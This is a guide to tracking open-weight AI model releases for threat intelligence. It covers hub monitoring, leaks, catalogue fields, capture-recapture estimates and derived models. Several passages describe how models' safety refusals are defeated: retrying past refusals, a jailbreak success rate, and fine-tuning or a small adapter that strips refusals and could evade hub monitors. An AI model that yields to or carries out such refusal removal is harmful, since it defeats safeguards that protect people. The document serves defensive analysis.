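# Monitoring open-source AI model releases for threat intelligence

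## What open-weight models are and why threat analysts track them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These parameters, called weights, are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Once others have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. Government institutes, researchers and security analysts therefore monitor new releases to learn what the models can do and whether attackers have started using them.

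The example here is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model tested.

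Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 receives files of numbers, called weights, which do nothing until a program loads them into memory and calculates with them. In this calculation, called inference, the program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the weights to produce a likely next token, and repeats that step until the answer is complete. Inference leaves the weights unchanged. The holder can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, such as text in a language it handles badly. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also describes changes that need no new data, including quantization (storing each weight with less precision) and merging several models into one. These changes typically take far less skill and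 computing power than training a model from scratch.

People often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight, but open-source is the stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, reads that definition as requiring the training data and code along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) sets a lower requirement, a "data recipe", and finds that none of sixteen notable open releases supplies one. It also describes a full release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model. The distinction matters less for threat analysis than for science, and De Gregorio applies his argument to both kinds of model, since the developer loses control either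 way. But without the training data, outsiders cannot look up what a model may have learned, so they have to test it.

### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can log requests, run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous text) on inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. When someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix the safeguard for all users at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. AISI considers these options permanently lost once the weights are public.

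When someone runs a copy of GLM-5.2 on a private server, no requests reach Z.ai, there is no account to ban, and the only filters are those the server's owner installed. Z.ai could delete the files from its own pages and ask others to do the same, but existing copies would still work and their holders could share them. Licence terms that forbid certain uses still apply, though NTIA notes in its report that they can be hard to enforce. NTIA also describes how Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which no single party controls distribution.

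Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this is one safeguard that remains in the weights people download. Anyone able to fine-tune the model can often remove it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), but AISI got past the refusals without fine-tuning by retrying a few times.

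Models vary widely in how well their refusals hold, even before anyone alters the weights. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a prompting trick meant to defeat refusals, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The US models included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so open-weight models don't necessarily have weak refusals. But anyone who has the weights can remove strong refusals as well as weak ones.

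Open and closed models differ less clearly in practice than in principle. People jailbreak closed models too, and some closed developers let customers fine-tune through an API. Many people who use open-weight models don't hold the weights but rent access from a hosting company, which can log, filter and ban much as a closed developer does. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are the most likely to depend on commercial data centres. This dependence affects whether a takedown request works. Developers lose control completely only when people run a copy on machines they control.

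### What users gain

The benefits also come from having the weights. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own computers without sending records to the developer. Public bodies want this too. In *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and warned that local hosting still requires testing, access controls and oversight. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal.

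People who have a model's weights can also adapt it for their own work. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report for which three American companies explained why they chose Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the limited flexibility of proprietary ones.

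The developer of a closed model can change or retire it, and customers have to adapt. Open weights saved on a company's own disk don't change, so the company can keep building on the same model, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on it years later. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. According to NTIA, open weights also weaken a few large developers' hold on the market and let people with few resources take part in AI research.

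Lower cost is the benefit that companies cite most readily, but it is the hardest to state in one figure. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cited lower AI costs when it asked US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). According to the congressional report, US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Price per token is misleading, however, if the cheaper model needs more tokens to finish the job. When AISI compared prices on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a difference of about 2.5 times. In 2025, NIST had found the reverse for an earlier pair, with one US model 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model at similar performance. Self-hosting also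 adds costs. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge.

### Four questions for threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about what attackers can do, intend to do and are doing, collected and assessed to help defenders act. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* gives an example from December 2026 involving closed models. AISI had found that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge organisations to take needless services off the internet and deal with vulnerabilities within hours. He did not need evidence that a criminal had used either model to give this warning, but he noted that the developers'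 cyber safeguards were off and that the result did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Analysts have to determine separately whether an open-weight model exists, what it can do, who can run it, and whether anyone is misusing it.

The existence of GLM-5.2 is the easiest thing to establish about it, because Z.ai announced the release and published the files. Its capabilities have to be tested. AISI gave the model 70 short tasks that tested skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws, and had it attempt long attacks on simulated networks.

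Who can run a model depends on hardware and money. AISI estimates from advertised prices that one attempt at a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Almost any criminal willing to use a hosting company could afford that. Those who don't want a hosting company to see what they are doing need their own machines, which limits the models they can run. On the general capability index that Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it.

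Showing that a model has been misused requires evidence from attacks, such as recovered malware, server logs or criminals' own messages. De Gregorio explains that this evidence seldom points to a particular model because users can disable a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in the output) and private use leaves no record with the developer. Incident reports are often vague about which model was used. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but doesn't name the model behind any of them.

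Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. GLM-5.2's test scores do not show that any attacker has loaded it, and a lack of sightings is weak evidence against its use on private machines.

### How monitoring became government policy

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government develop the ability to monitor risks from open-weight models but "refrain from immediately restricting" them (NTIA press release, 2024). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked for advice on powerful models with widely available weights, and NTIA drew on 332 public comments to prepare that advice. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

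NTIA argued against an early ban mainly because it would cut off the evidence needed to judge the risk. The report also contains the best objection to waiting, which is that proof of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model was released, when nobody could remove the capability. In response, NTIA proposed watching closed models for early signs of what open ones would later do, and measuring the interval between them, which it called the "policymaking runway". (In July 2026, AISI put that interval at four to seven months on cyber tasks.) The government would choose indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each risk in advance. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

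That advice came from an earlier administration and concerned the models of its day. The next administration kept the testing but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. CAISI's tasks included evaluating the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it to publish evaluations of China's frontier models (the most capable of their time). CAISI's instructions are based on a system's country of origin, whereas NTIA had asked about open weights from any country. The two categories overlap heavily in practice, because the Chinese developers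 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish weights.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported on 5 August that the administration's voluntary pre-release reviews exempted open-weight models and that officials were considering a change. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to include open-weight models in the reviews.

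### Who does the work, and what each can see

Developers of open-weight models do little of this testing themselves, or publish little of it, so outsiders have to do it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 against four evaluation standards suited to open weights. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

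AISI, founded in 2023, is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its usual advantage is access to closed models before launch, but that access depends on goodwill. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes how Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of its model Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and how the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until US authorities had tested them. AISI doesn't need such permission to study models whose weights are published. It can learn what these models are capable of, but it can't see who else has downloaded them.

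CAISI does similar work with less money. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its tasks are essentially the same. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its funding at $10million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It has not stopped publishing altogether, since NIST's news list includes guidance on preparing for incidents under the new name. Testing also costs money even when the weights are free, and MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes NIST's search for companies able to host open-weight models for CAISI. CAISI and the UK institute also pool their work, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

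Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index to compare open and closed models over time. The comparison uses scores and release dates, which contain no information about attackers.

Model hubs can track uploads and downloads, but not what happens to a model after it is downloaded. Hugging Face alone hosts more than three million public models, by its own count as relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Routing services, which pass users' requests on to various models, can track actual use, but only for requests that go through them. In OpenRouter's data for August 2026, open-weight models accounted for 60% of American token requests. According to the congressional report that Uren discusses, such data could "drastically understate" the total because it excludes use on private machines.

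Security firms investigate break-ins and collect malware, so they may be the first to encounter a misused model, though they often can't tell which one it was. Some now help with testing too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* lists Cisco and Hugging Face among the contributors to Model Risk Bench, a set of risk tests that the chip maker Nvidia released in December 2026. Nvidia promotes its own open models and expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own a leading hub for open models while also developing them and leading the work on a test of their risks.

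## Finding new model releases

No register lists every open-weight model. Developers publish where and when they like, and most don't have to notify anyone. An analyst therefore sets up monitoring for several sources, starting with the quickest and easiest, and records the findings in a single catalogue.

### Developers' announcements

Analysts usually start with a watchlist of developers and the blogs and social media accounts where each one announces its models. A program can check these pages every few minutes, so the analyst learns of a major release on the day it happens, along with the developer's name for the model and its claimed test scores. Some developers post on social media first. For example, Mistral AI posted the BitTorrent link for Mixtral 8x7B on X in December 2023, three days before it published a blog post about the model.

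Developers sometimes announce a model before releasing its weights. In its September 2026 charts, Mozilla used a separate category for models with promised but unreleased weights. Such a model is closed until the files are available, so the analyst should record it as "promised" and check again later.

A watchlist misses developers who aren't on it and releases that nobody announces. In March 2025, DeepSeek uploaded a new version of its V3 model to Hugging Face before announcing or documenting it. Individuals and small teams often upload a model without mentioning it anywhere else.

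### Hub listings

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds its weights, its licence and usually a model card, where the uploader documents the model. Programs can query these repositories through the hub's API. The OECD's methodological note *Hugging Face* describes using the API to retrieve information on models and datasets. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a paper under anonymous review, researchers used the hub's records to compile more than 200 attributes for each of 851,000 models, along with weekly download counts from June 2020 to August 2025.

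A basic monitor fetches the hub's newest repositories every hour, compares their names with those it has already stored, and reports the new ones. It can miss releases because developers often prepare a repository in private and make it public on release day, but the hub keeps the original creation date. A search for repositories created since yesterday will miss one that a developer created last week and made public this morning. For developers on the watchlist, it's safer to fetch the full list of public repositories each time and compare it with the previous list. The analyst also needs a second monitor for ModelScope, the hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, because a developer may publish there first or only there.

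Monitoring the hub is fast, but it returns far too many results. Hugging Face published its Fall 2026 report, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), counts one million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (web apps that often demonstrate a model) on the hub, in addition to its more than three million public models. Users created about two million repositories in the first ten months of the year. That figure almost certainly includes datasets and Spaces, because the number of public models grew much more slowly. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report, gives a rise from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, which is about 2,500 additional models a day.

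No team can read 2,500 model cards a day. 凤凰网 reported that programs identifying themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. Agents that didn't identify themselves would add to that share.

The analyst has to filter the results, but every filter can miss relevant models or find them late. Dropping models below a certain size removes small specialist ones. Ranking by downloads delays the discovery of models from unknown accounts. Excluding anything with a declared base model shortens the list a great deal, because many repositories hold converted or altered copies of known models, but it also removes versions fine-tuned for crime. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a release report built from the Hugging Face API, lists only fifteen notable releases between 16 June and 14 July 2026, ranging from 556 million to 952 billion parameters. At the growth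 rate above, the hub gained roughly 70,000 models over the same 29 days.

### Curated trackers

Some people publish their own selections of models, which saves the analyst much of this filtering. In September 2026, *Artifacts Hub*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, listed 817 models from 270 organisations. Hugging Face had three million public models, so that is about one listed model for every 3,700.

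The list began as Nathan Lambert's personal selection. In Interconnects' *Artifacts Log 1*, he promised readers recent open language models, datasets and "anything else that catches my eye". The team now selects models more systematically. According to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, it tracks data on every model on Hugging Face, analyses a few thousand language models and picks several hundred by hand.

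A list this small can still be useful because people ignore most of what is on the hub. In the summer figures that 华尔街见闻 reported, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 total downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Training a highly capable model from scratch is also expensive, so major advances tend to come from a limited number of developers, and a list covering 270 organisations probably includes most of them. An analyst with one afternoon a week would learn more from these 817 entries than from a random sample of the hub.

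But even 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 repositories, so the list leaves out most of the models that people download in any quantity. It covers releases from the previous two years, though older models still work. It concentrates on text models and on generative models that also handle images or other media, so most biological tools fall outside it. The editors also choose from models trending on Hugging Face, and a criminal's fine-tuned model shared with a few dozen people would not trend.

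Curated lists are also slower than hub monitors. The Artifacts Hub opened with 792 models and had 817 in September, a rise that exactly matches the 25 models in the batch then on display. That batch included Google's TimesFM 3.0, released on 24 August, and Inclusion AI's LLaDA2.2-mini, released on 5 September. If the editors published the whole batch at once, they listed TimesFM 3.0 at least twelve days after its release.

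### Hosting services and code repositories

Hosting companies publish lists of the models they offer, and may add a new model within days of its release if they expect customers to want it. These lists can reveal models that seem unimportant from hub statistics. Tencent's Hy4 preview had only 6,400 Hugging Face downloads in 30 days but processed 1.9 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, according to the Interconnects page. An analyst who sorted new repositories by downloads could easily have missed it.

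A model's presence on a hosting list doesn't prove that its weights are public, so the analyst still has to find the files. Mozilla's chart of the most-used models on OpenRouter, for example, has a "licence unconfirmed" category. Hosting lists also miss models with few potential customers, including many small ones that people run on their own machines.

Public test sites sometimes give an earlier sign of a release. LMSYS ran a site where visitors compared chatbots, and its policy let developers test unreleased models there under anonymous names (quoted in Willison, 2024). An unfamiliar entry that performs well suggests a release is coming, but outsiders can't tell who made the model or whether its weights will be public.

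Code repositories can reveal a model before its release. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of more than five million AI-related projects on GitHub by late 2025, which is far too many to read. The analyst can instead watch the few widely used programs that load and run model weights. A model with a new internal design needs new code in these programs, and developers often submit that code before the release so that people can use the model on the first day. The code may contain the model's name and details of its structure. This method gives no warning of models that reuse an existing design, as most derived models do.

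### Biological tools

Code repositories are particularly important for biology because academic groups often publish their models there or on a laboratory website, alongside a paper. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the term "AI-enabled biological tools" includes biological foundation models (large general models trained on biological data), specialised analytical tools and parts of automated workflows. Many of these tools work with protein structures or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, so searches for new language models won't find them.

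Specialists have built separate catalogues of AI-enabled biological tools. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced a Global Risk Index of these tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results. The researchers assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and another 15 Amber, meaning each needed its own follow-up assessment. Several of the Red tools could help with tasks such as predicting mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. More than a thousand AI-enabled biological tools existed by then, so the index covered only the most advanced.

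Presenting *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* in January, Zakaria (2026) called biological design tools "a different threat surface to LLMs" (large language models). Adding a few biology companies to a language-model watchlist is therefore not enough, because judging whether a new protein model matters takes someone who understands what it predicts.

A one-off index goes out of date as new tools appear, and RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. It is developing the Risk Index Observatory as a continuously updated successor. RAND says it will "eventually" add automated web searches to find new tools in near-real time, so analysts can't depend on them yet. A specialised language model would then read the technical descriptions and initially screen the tools for risk, and experts would review those it marked as priorities. The public would see summaries, while trusted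 government users would get detailed assessments.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) publishes a periodic *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. Its winter edition came out in March 2026, and a spring edition followed. Such scans include expert judgement, but they may not cover a new tool until weeks or months after its release.

凤凰网 reported that uploads of science models to Hugging Face rose from about 6,200 between 1 January and 20 November 2025 to 14,800 in the same period of 2026. That category is much wider than biology, but the increase makes it worthwhile to search general hubs regularly for biological terms. Some of the riskiest tools may never be released publicly. NTI has proposed managed access, in which developers check users' legitimacy and vary their access according to risk.

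### Legal notices

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of some models, including open-weight ones. The rule covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, once they meet the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test or the developer learns that it will, and makes no exception for open weights.

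A developer may know during training that a model will cross the threshold, so the notice can arrive before the release. But it goes to the Commission, not to the public. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk (roughly, those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm) and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model. The list can confirm to an outside analyst that a model is important, but the analyst will usually have learned of the model from other sources first.

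The threshold also leaves out many capable models. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion of them for each token, according to the Artifacts Hub. By this rule, Z.ai would have had to train it on about 93 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations:

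10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 18 billion) ≈ 93 trillion

The rule counts only computation from the main training run, so the result is a rough guide. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also designate a model that a developer failed to report, but to learn that the model exists, it needs the same announcements and hub searches as everyone else.

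The Act's other duties provide little information for a catalogue. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes exceptions for open-source models. Hugging Face's guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) also describes full or partial exemptions for models under free and open-source licences. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers may submit their notices more punctually as a result, but enforcement doesn't make those notices public.

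### Leaks, file sharing and private exchange

Some weights circulate without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone shared them through BitTorrent on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive later said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. A tool monitoring Hugging Face could have found the model within an hour, but the listing did not identify its developer.

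Outsiders learned of both leaks because the people responsible posted the files publicly. Someone who steals weights to sell or use them has good reason to keep quiet, so the known cases don't indicate how many others there have been.

File-sharing networks have no model cards or organisation pages, so an analyst finds shared models by searching forums and chat groups for links, or torrent indexes for model names. Each torrent has an identifier calculated from its contents, which helps the analyst recognise the same torrent when someone posts it elsewhere, but the identifier changes if a user repackages the files. The analyst may find a popular leak within hours because people discuss it openly, but may miss an obscure one for as long as the files circulate.

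Private transfers leave even less to find. A company may deliver weights to a customer under contract, a researcher may hand a colleague a disk, or a criminal may sell a fine-tuned model in a closed chat. Analysts may learn of such a transfer months later from an informant, a seized computer or a careless remark, or never. The catalogue can include reports of these transfers, but it should mark them as unconfirmed until someone has examined the files, because a seller may advertise a model that doesn't exist or is only a renamed copy of a public one.

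### What to record for each model

A catalogue entry should contain enough information for another analyst to find the same files, or to understand what they were if the publisher has deleted them.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Account name, the organisation behind it, and the evidence for that link |
| Dates | Day the weights became available, day the analyst first saw them, and the source that led there |
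| File hashes | A SHA-256 value for each weight file |
| Licence | Name, version and full text |
| Size | Total parameters, parameters active for each token, and file size |
| Stated base model | The model that the publisher names as the starting point |
| Stated test scores | Scores, benchmark versions and test settings, as the publisher gives them |
| Documentation | Dated copies of the model card and any technical report |

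A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same SHA-256 hash, and changing a single byte produces a different one, so the analyst can recognise an exact copy under another name. Hugging Face displays these hashes for large files, so the analyst can record them without downloading the weights.

Each model needs its own licence field because one developer may use several licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence on 26 August 2026 and released GLM-5.3 under Z.ai's own licence nine days later. The stated base model matters because the publisher's location can be a poor guide to a model's origin. *Latest open artifacts (#11)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) reports that about 60% of the models and other items in the series' earlier lists came from Western organisations, but most of those relied on Chinese models.

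The word "stated" marks the base model and test scores as the publisher's claims. If the publisher gives no base model, the entry should read "none stated", because a blank might mean that the analyst forgot to look. Entries should also mark missing numbers. The Artifacts Hub, for example, labels some models "not scored" where it lacks the data, and explains that this does not mean a score of zero.

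The analyst should save the documentation on the first day. Publishers revise model cards. Hugging Face keeps the earlier versions, but they disappear from the site if the owner deletes the repository. Weights take up more space than documentation, and at two bytes per parameter, those of GLM-5.3-Flash would fill 640 gigabytes. A small team can keep the documentation for every model in its catalogue, but may have room for the weights of only those it expects to test.

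### Estimating how many models were missed

The overlap between two lists of models can give a rough idea of how many models are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

In a hypothetical example, two analysts separately list the notable open-weight models released in one quarter. List A has 120 models and list B has 90, with 72 on both. List A therefore contains 72 of the 90 models on list B, or 80%. If list B is a fair sample of all the models, list A should also contain about 80% of the total, so the total is 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

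120 × 90 ÷ 72 = 150

Together the lists contain 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different models. The estimate therefore implies that both analysts missed 12.

This works only if being on one list makes a model no more likely to be on the other. Real lists rarely meet that condition, because analysts read the same announcements. Both analysts will probably find a model that a famous company promotes and may miss one that a student uploads without comment. The shared announcements increase the overlap, and since the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

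The same three numbers could come from a quarter with 200 releases. Suppose developers announced 80 of them and uploaded the other 120 quietly:

| Hypothetical releases | Total | On list A | On list B | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 80 | 80 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Unannounced | 120 | 40 | 27 | 9 | 62 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 90 | 72 | 62 |

The analysts would see the same data as before and would again estimate that they had missed 12 models, when they had missed 62, all of which nobody announced. If the two lists had been independent, 200 releases would have produced an overlap of about 54, not 72.

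The sources in this section make that error likely. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, takes its main data from Hugging Face, as do the Artifacts Hub and *Four weeks of open weights*. Comparing any two of them can't reveal a model that never reached Hugging Face. A better comparison would pair a hub-based list with one compiled from forums, code repositories or Chinese-language sources. This can cause the opposite error if the two lists cover mostly different kinds of model, because the overlap will then be too small and the estimate too high. Failing to match two entries for the same model also reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

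Analysts can partly correct the estimate by recording how each model became public. In the hypothetical quarter, they could apply the formula separately to announced and unannounced models. The results would be 80 × 63 ÷ 63 = 80 and 40 × 27 ÷ 9 = 120, which add up to the true total of 200. Real groups won't separate so neatly, because some unannounced models are much easier to find than others. The estimate for unannounced models is also sensitive to chance, because only nine appear on both lists. With six shared models it would be 180, and with twelve it would be 90. Neither estimate includes models that circulate only in private, since they could not appear on either list.

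## Identifying versions, copies and derived models

An analyst can't tell from a model's name which weights produced a test score. Developers often use one name for a preview, the final weights and several compressed copies, and anyone can upload existing weights under a new name. Before comparing two entries in the catalogue, the analyst has to work out whether they describe the same files, related files or unrelated ones.

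### One name, several versions

On 6 October 2026 Mistral AI opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Mistral wrote in its launch post, quoted in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, that the reinforcement learning run behind the preview was "still in flight". In this kind of post-training, the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, attributes the better results of the published weights to three more weeks of this training, and Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4* also gives about three weeks. Mistral confirmed that training continued after the preview opened. The three-week figure comes from the press reports, though it fits the 21 days between the two dates.

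The model's reported ranking changed too. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that the preview trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, on the software engineering test DeepSWE. Punto Informatico ranked the published version ahead of both at programming. These comparisons may not use the same tests, so they can't show how much the extra training improved the model. But an analyst who filed the preview's scores under "Mistral Large 4" would probably have underrated the published weights.

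Safeguards also differed between versions. Journal du Net reported that Mistral would monitor the public preview and automatically block malicious requests, while selected security companies and state authorities would use a private API. CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals* reported that those testers would get a version with fewer safety restrictions. Mistral reported that the published model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three test sets. It also warned that its API protections don't automatically apply when people host the weights themselves.

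Mistral also planned compressed copies in the FP8 and FP4 formats, which use eight and four bits for each parameter. Compression can weaken a model more on some tasks than on others. The model card for an earlier compressed model, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, warns that performance drops when the model handles more than about 64,000 tokens at once, and recommends the FP8 weights for such cases. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* page has a similar warning about its four-bit copy. A test made of short questions could miss this weakness, which might matter in a long simulated attack where the model has to keep track of a lot of earlier output.

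### One set of weights, several hosts

Two hosting companies can load identical files and get different results because each chooses its own inference software, numerical precision and limit on input length. Each also sets default instructions and the template that puts a conversation into the format used in training.

In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on mathematics through several hosts. The model scored about 93% on many of them but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft traced the problem to an older version of its inference software, which ignored the requested level of reasoning and always used the medium setting. Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high reasoning modes, so a score for it means little unless the tester states the mode.

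An analyst who tests downloaded weights should record the file hashes, software version and settings with each result. Hugging Face gives every revision of a repository its own identifier. The analyst should record that too, because a program that loads a model by name alone normally gets the latest revision, which may not be the one tested.

Hosted models are harder to identify because the hosting company can replace the files without changing the model's name. The analyst can record the host, date and settings, then send the same prompts to the hosted model and a local copy and compare the answers. Small numerical differences between machines can change some answers even when the weights match, so the analyst first needs to know how much the answers from two local copies differ on different hardware.

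### Kinds of derived model

| Kind | What the maker does | Possible effect on capability | Possible effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Trains an existing model further on new data | Improves some skills and sometimes weakens others | Removes or strengthens refusals, sometimes by accident |
| Merged | Combines the weights of two or more models | Combines their skills or damages them | Weakens refusals if one of the models lacks them |
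| Compressed | Stores weights less precisely or removes some of them | Usually loses some performance, often unevenly | Often leaves refusals in place, but may shift them |
| Distilled | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | Passes on skills that the chosen outputs demonstrate | Passes on refusals only if the training outputs include them |

People often publish a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original weights. The June 2026 snapshot of *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen model family. Adapters make up 94,320 of them, or 70%.

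The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves an original block of weights W alone and trains two much smaller blocks, B and A. Their product has the same shape as W, so the user can add it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. Someone could therefore remove a large model's refusals and share the change as a small file, which a hub monitor that ignores small uploads would miss.

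The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' parameters, λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Merging this way tends to work when both models come from the same base model. Otherwise, parameters in matching positions usually have unrelated functions, and averaging them produces a broken model.

A distilled model can have two origins. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen models on answers from its own reasoning model, R1, and published the results under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. That model's architecture and initial weights come from Qwen, while much of its reasoning behaviour comes from R1, so an analyst who recorded only one origin would have an incomplete account of the model.

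### What uploaders declare

The easiest way to find out which model a release is derived from is to read what the uploader wrote. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model and state whether their version is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The site builds family trees from these entries, and *The ATOM Report* uses Hugging Face data to find which models people choose as a base.

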